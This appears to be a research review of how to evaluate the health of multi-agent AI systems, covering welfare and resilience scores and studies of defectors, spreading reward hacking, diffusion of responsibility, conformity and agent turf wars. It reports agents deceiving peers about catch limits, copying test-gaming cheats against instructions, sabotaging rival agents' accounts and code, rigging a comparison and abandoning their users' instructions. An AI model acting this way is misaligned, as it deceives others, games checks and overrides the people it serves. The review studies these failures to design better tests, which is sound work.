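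In the published scores, a Mistral-7B group that collapses in the first round looks much healthier than a GPT-5-mini group that lasts six rounds. The order reverses when both groups are scored on the same scale, so comparisons between models are unreliable. The paper's main finding still holds, because an uncooperative agent lowers every model's score under either scoring method.

Even on one scale, the cooperative Mistral-7B groups score 35.4 after immediately destroying their resource, mostly because they divided it evenly and some catches stayed within the limit. Weighting the five measures equally isn't neutral either, because four of them (survival time, survival rate, gain and over-usage) depend heavily on whether the resource lasts. The fifth is equality.

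### A stability score

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, combine three measures into one score and then search for the rules that maximise it. Six agents in two teams gather materials for two building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. The score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

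where P is the share of the projects completed, V the share of agents still alive at the end and C the frequency of aggressive acts. Kumar and colleagues compared four sets of rules, with ten runs each:

| Rules | Projects completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
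| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by automated search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The search repeatedly had a language model revise the rules and kept the versions that scored best. The most important rule it found was to deposit materials immediately. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest used 62% of their actions for communication and similar social acts. Under the evolved rules, that share fell to 0.9% because each agent could predict what the others would do.

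The result is convincing evidence that specific rules raised output in this game, but the name "stability" overstates what the score measured. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed 33% and the score can't exceed 0.6. Three of the four sets of rules reached the survival limit, and nearly all of the difference between the lowest and highest scores among those three comes from output.

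Kumar and colleagues checked 27 combinations of weights. In every one, the evolved rules beat the helpful, harmless and honest rules, which beat sabotage. Changing the weights could not have changed this order, because each set of rules is at least as good as the next on all three measures. The weights matter only for comparing the helpful, harmless and honest rules with Claude's, which produced more output and more conflict. The helpful, harmless and honest rules would score higher than Claude's if conflict had more than about 2.3 times the weight of output.

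The score also misses failures that the paper describes. The paper criticises total output as a measure because one agent might do all the work, yet the score doesn't measure how work is divided among agents. Under the game's rules, a society fails if both survivors belong to the same team, but such a society could still score 0.6. And because the score cannot go below 0, it can't distinguish the sabotage rules, which would have scored −0.07 without that floor, from anything worse.

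### One score or several minimum standards

An average lets a good score on one component offset a disastrous score on another. A system that scores 100% on four components and zero on the fifth averages 80%, the same as a system that scores 80% on all five. Multiplying the components, as Nash welfare multiplies utilities, would give zero to any group that never survives, but evaluators would still have to choose the components and their scales.

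Reporting measures of a system's health separately shows differences that an average can hide. *Emergence World* reports one figure for inequality in its simulated society's economy and another for how fast money circulates. It separates them because low inequality can result from hardly anyone trading, and a lot of trade can involve only a few agents. An average of the two figures could be the same in both cases.

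For deciding whether a system is healthy enough to use, minimum standards have an advantage over a weighted score, because a good result on one measure can't make up for failing another. In the System Health study, requiring survival in at least 80% of runs would pass only the cooperative groups of the two GPT models and Llama-3.1-405B. It would reject the cooperative group of Llama-3.3-70B, despite its published score of 79.7. Also requiring agents to achieve at least half the sustainable gain would reject Llama-3.1-405B, whose agents gained 58 out of 120, despite its published score of 94.3.

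Minimum standards have drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the levels, and when there are few runs, one extra collapse can change the verdict. They also don't reward progress below the minimum, which makes them poor targets for training. Some indicators are also unsuitable as standards. For example, Perolat and colleagues' agents would have failed a strict minimum for peace while their fighting was saving the orchard. It makes more sense to set minimums for what members need from the system, such as survival and a result no worse than they would get alone, and to use indicators like peace to find out how the system meets those needs.

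### Do simple games predict behaviour in use?

Even well-chosen measures describe a system only in the situation where they were taken. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. The games are much simpler than real settings, and models have probably read about them in training. Small changes in wording can alter what a model does. An agent may cooperate only because it lacks the strategic skill to exploit the others, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use.

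GovSim provides some evidence for the point about wording. Its three scenarios have the same underlying mathematics, but models sustained the fishery better than the pasture or the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to reason about because it involves only one quantity. Whatever the reason, a score from one scenario did not carry over to another with identical dynamics.

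An agent's behavior can also depend on its partners. Guo and colleagues' second game is an orchard much like Perolat's. When playing with copies of itself, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive much longer than the other models did, although no team kept one alive for a full round. When it played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did when the other models played with copies of themselves. Testing it only with copies would have overestimated its restraint among other models.

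The argument about poor strategy is weaker now than when the foundation made it in 2025. In the mixed orchard, Claude wrote in its notes that apples it leaves "mostly go to others", which is a sound reason for a self-interested agent to stop leaving them. This makes newer results easier to interpret, but doesn't show that they generalise.

The foundation proposes instead to study the properties that lead agents to cooperate, such as whether they keep commitments, model others accurately or favour some partners over others. Researchers would measure how each property affects group outcomes and, separately, how far a given agent has it. They would use simulations to test predictions, not as the evaluation itself. In GovSim, for example, agents' ability to form beliefs about one another correlated at 0.83 with how long their group survived, and prompting agents to ask what would happen if everyone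 acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. The foundation acknowledges that the approach could fail if researchers overlook or badly define an important property.

For teams that do practical work, it also helps to look at the process behind a good result. *AgentCollabBench* contains 900 tasks in software and data engineering that test for hidden failures, such as an agent dropping a requirement while the final output still looks correct. *Beyond Task Success* checks whether successful teams in a cooking game also avoid redundant work, respond to one another promptly and cope with a change of partner. A team that succeeds despite failing these checks may have been lucky or had an easy task.

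### Criteria, measures and blind spots

| Criterion | Possible measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward as a share of the best possible | Who gets it, who works for it and whether it lasts |
| Equality | One minus the Gini index of rewards | Agents that are equally poor, or that share the last of a resource |
| Sustainability | Survival time, or the average time of rewards | A resource that lasts but is underused; with average time, a resource stripped at the end |
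| Peace | Average number of agents not knocked out | Threats that work without an attack, and conflict that protects a resource |
| Participation | Effective number of contributors | Whether enough work gets done and whether those who do it share the benefit |
| No member worse off than alone | Each agent's utility minus what it could get alone | Subgroups that would gain by leaving, and unfair starting points |
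| No subgroup better off leaving (the core) | Each subgroup's total minus what it could get by itself | Inequality, harm to outsiders and how those left behind would respond |
| Sound process | Dropped requirements, redundant work, response to partners | Whether the team's goal is worth achieving |

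## Does a cooperating system stay healthy under shocks, defectors and bad examples?

Two cars that take turns on route A do well on efficiency, equality and peace, but only while both roads stay open and both cars keep to the arrangement. Resilience is how well a system maintains or regains its collective welfare after a disturbance, such as a lost resource, a member that stops cooperating or a bad example that others copy. Researchers can't tell from an undisturbed run how the system would respond, so they create the disturbance themselves.

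### A score for resilience

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, proposed a score that compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed baseline. It uses several indicators of welfare, such as the number of apples left in an orchard and how equally agents share the harvest. For each indicator, let t₁ be the time of the shock, t₂ the low point and t₃ the end of the recovery period. The indicator's score is

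ρ = [t₁ + F(t₂ − t₁) + G(t₃ − t₂)] / t₃,

where F is the indicator's average level between the shock and the low point, as a share of the baseline over the same steps, and G is the same share between the low point and the end. Suppose a shock comes at step 40, the low point at step 60 and the end at step 100, with F = 0.6 and G = 0.8. The score is (40 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 40)/100 = 0.84. An undisturbed run scores 1.

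The last step takes the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, so that good results on some can't hide a collapse in another. If three indicators score 0.84 and a fourth scores 0.2, their ordinary average is 0.68 but their harmonic mean is 0.47.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), two later papers from the same group, print F and G as sums of the ratio to the baseline over all the steps, rather than averages. With sums, an undisturbed run with the same timing would score (40 + 20² + 40²)/100 = 20.4. The 2025 paper treats 1 as the undisturbed score and reports values such as 0.79, so its calculations probably used averages.

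Even in the original version, a late shock lowers the score less, because the steps before it count as perfect. If the same shock and response came 100 steps later, the score would be 0.92 instead of 0.84. For two successive shocks, the method averages their scores and multiplies the result by 1 plus the improvement. A system that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 both times gets only 0.8. The bonus rewards learning, but it can also favour a system that handled the first shock badly.

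### People and GPT-4 in an orchard

The 2025 paper compared groups of people with groups of agents running GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Both kinds of group harvested apples from six trees, and a tree that lost its last apple never grew back. A greedy bot harvested throughout. One to three times per game, the program removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but left the last apple on a tree. In some groups, people could talk to one another or agents could exchange text messages.

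The human groups were consistently more resilient than the GPT-4 groups. Communication helped people only slightly, but it helped the GPT-4 groups a good deal, except under the most severe shocks. People and agents shared the apples about equally well and ate about equally often. The main difference was that people tended to leave the last apples on the trees. In a longer version with slower regrowth, people had about 60% of the trees on average over 1,000 steps. The researchers didn't run GPT-4 in that version because its groups had already emptied the trees within 250 steps in the shorter one.

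The humans' lead may partly reflect better harvesting in general, because the 2025 study gave all groups the same baseline so that it could compare them. The 2024 method compares each group with its own undisturbed performance, so a group that always does badly can still score 1. With a shared baseline, if a shock cuts two groups' results by a quarter, one might fall from 1.2 to 0.9 times the baseline and the other from 0.8 to 0.6. The first group would score higher, although both lost the same share. The model's age also limits what the comparison can show about current agents. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 orchard, though, no team of recent models kept the trees alive for a full round either.

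The score can also guide training. In the 2026 paper, the researchers ranked recorded runs by resilience and inferred a reward function that gave higher totals to the more resilient runs. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual reward exhausted the shared resource less often.

### One altered member

A group can also fail because of one member. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI. In one set, most users wanted to exploit others, and in another, most wanted to help. They then placed the copies in GovSim's shared fishery, where five agents can sustain a full lake indefinitely by each catching 10 tons a month.

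| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

Earlier fishery experiments scripted a defector's behaviour, but here nobody told the agent to overfish or lie. In every run, the agent trained on exploitative users privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When it promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded it the following month 82% of the time. In one run, the lake collapsed in the fourth month. An agent called Luke had caught 30 tons in the first month and agreed to keep to 10 from then on, but then planned to take 12 because it could pass off the excess as "a minor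 oversight".

This run also shows why recovery can be harder than maintenance. Luke and the other four removed 70 tons in the first month, and the remaining 30 doubled to 60. From then on, the group could take only 30 tons a month, or 6 tons each, without shrinking the stock further. Even if Luke had kept its promise, all five taking the old limit of 10 tons each would have removed 50 of the 60 tons.

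The type of training also matters. With one agent trained on texts about misbehaving AI instead, 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. Groups made up entirely of agents trained on helpful users did worse than groups of the original model. This may be partly because the training sometimes made agents fail to follow the simulation's response format, a problem that Kumar and colleagues reduced but didn't eliminate with further training.

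### How cheating spreads

Ordinary agents can start to misbehave after seeing a teammate do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed, or cheat. Most of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna.

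Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The higher rate came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

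Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the label "accepted" acts as permission and that the code itself supplies a method that works. The experiments support both explanations, because changing only the label changed how often agents copied the cheat, but many copied it even when the label was "rejected".

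Warnings worked well if they came early enough. When the record showed one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

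The habit of cheating did not always carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a fresh agent for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

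Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study where an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Vaid's experiment also makes cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution can pass. Just seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

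### When safety is nobody's job

Teams can also become less safe without a bad example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethics. In ten tasks, based on cases that US regulators had penalised, the agents wrote consulting proposals, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, they built software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

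With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the team proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. Single agents refused more requests, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow parts and often left out the ethical constraints. Agents that did raise concerns had little influence, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment but stayed the same in news recommendation. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap.

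*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In its sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, and even if all the others were discharged, the average cost would be $1,445.

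A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos Preview team missed about 17 more of the 28 cases than the single agent did, and saved $3,500 on each. In a news-recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not predict its result on the other.

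Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, to notice that it would miss patients and to fix it once they had noticed. The researchers then estimated how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, and how much of that gain remained after allowing for these three behaviours:

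| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (percentage points) | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have helped by making individual decisions more cautious, and using both was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either.

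The evidence that a safety lead helps is stronger than the evidence that diffusion of responsibility causes the problem. The researchers introduced the safety lead themselves, so they could compare teams with and without one. They measured diffusion of responsibility with a language model that was given each run's transcript and outcome, although it had to quote evidence. The three behaviours also explained less of the gap in the news task. Both studies used tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal, and the second tested only Claude models.

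### Conformity and lost diversity

Agents running the same model often make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected together. Similar behaviour also led Anthropic's agents to flood their shared job queue with millions of requests.

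Conformity makes it more likely that all the agents in a system will make the same mistake at once. If five agents each have an independent 10% chance of making a certain mistake, all five will make it in about one run in 100,000. If they always act alike, all five will make it in about one run in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so an evaluation that reports only the average would miss the difference.

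Agents also follow one another's opinions. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, each agent learned what the rest of its group thought and then chose one of two positions. Let m be the share supporting the first position minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chose the first position closely followed

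P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β is the strength of conformity, h is the agents' own bias, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first position 69% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts out supporting the second position, the group can settle with about 94% still supporting it, because the pull of the majority outweighs the bias. With h = 0.3, the bias is strong enough to move the group to the first position. For β = 2, this shift happens once h exceeds about 0.27.

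A temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect. On a question about classifying gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On a question about renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. With the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 questions allowed such lasting switches. The researchers call the switched state "misaligned", but this means only that the group chose the opposite of what it would have chosen if it had started evenly split, which may or may not be harmful.

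Agreement can also be superficial. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 64% and 94% of agents publicly followed a norm they privately opposed, and a single open dissenter rarely set off a wider change. Asking agents for their views in private could reveal this hidden disagreement.

In creative work, agents waste effort when their ideas are similar. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write research proposals and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas. The number per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. That works out to about 3.1 and 3.3 ideas per group, so more than doubling the group size added almost no distinct ideas.

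The structure of the group affected diversity more than quality. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.1 for diversity and 7.9 out of 10 for quality, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7 and 8.5. Agents that wrote down ideas independently before talking started with more diverse ideas, and splitting agents into subgroups kept disagreement going for longer. The extra variety is more likely to justify the lower quality when someone will choose the best of many proposals than when the group needs one sound plan.

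### Turf wars

Agents can also start fighting when their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours, they came to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes and disguised their own code as a rival's.

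The outcome depended on the model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

A truce between agents may not be good for their principals. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. An observer who measured only whether the agents stopped fighting would count this as a success. Other agents instead explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which gave the principals a chance to decide.

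### Testing beyond calm conditions

A system's results in calm conditions may not predict how it compares with others under stress. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026) tested five arrangements of agents that assessed risks at a bank, first from clean information and then from information that was contradictory, excessive, ambiguous or out of date. Their quality scores were between 0.81 and 0.84 with clean information, and all fell by about a third under stress. The arrangement with the highest clean score, which combined three independent analyses, had the lowest score under stress. The differences were small, about 0.02, so the shared decline is firmer evidence than the change in order.

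More calm runs don't solve the problem. If a system completes 100 independent runs without collapsing, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a million such runs would provide no direct evidence about a defector or a shock that never appeared in them. A useful test introduces one disturbance at a time and compares the result with an otherwise identical run:

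| Disturbance | What to observe | Sign of poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part of a shared resource | How much agents take afterwards | They keep a limit that the smaller resource can't support |
| Replace one member with a defector | Whether the others can contain the damage | The group collapses although the others object |
| Put an accepted cheat in the shared record | Cheating among agents that see it | Honest agents copy it |
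| Leave safety out of the divided tasks | Whether anyone tests the complete product | Agents notice harm but leave it to others |
| Give agents conflicting instructions | Whether they consult their principals | They sabotage one another |
| Add stubborn agents, then remove them | The group's choices before and after | The group does not return to its earlier choice |

Technical faults need their own tests. *MA-Mesh* (2026) stops agents in the middle of a task, or corrupts their instructions or the messages between them. The size of the fault matters too. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) found that agents in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma began to exploit partners that responded slowly. Cooperation fell as delays grew but recovered when they became very long. Testing only with no delay and with a very long one could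 therefore miss the worst case.

Remedies need testing as well. A safety lead helps because one agent takes responsibility for the whole system, but the team then depends on that agent. Testers should check what happens when the lead stops responding, receives false information or copies a teammate's cheating.
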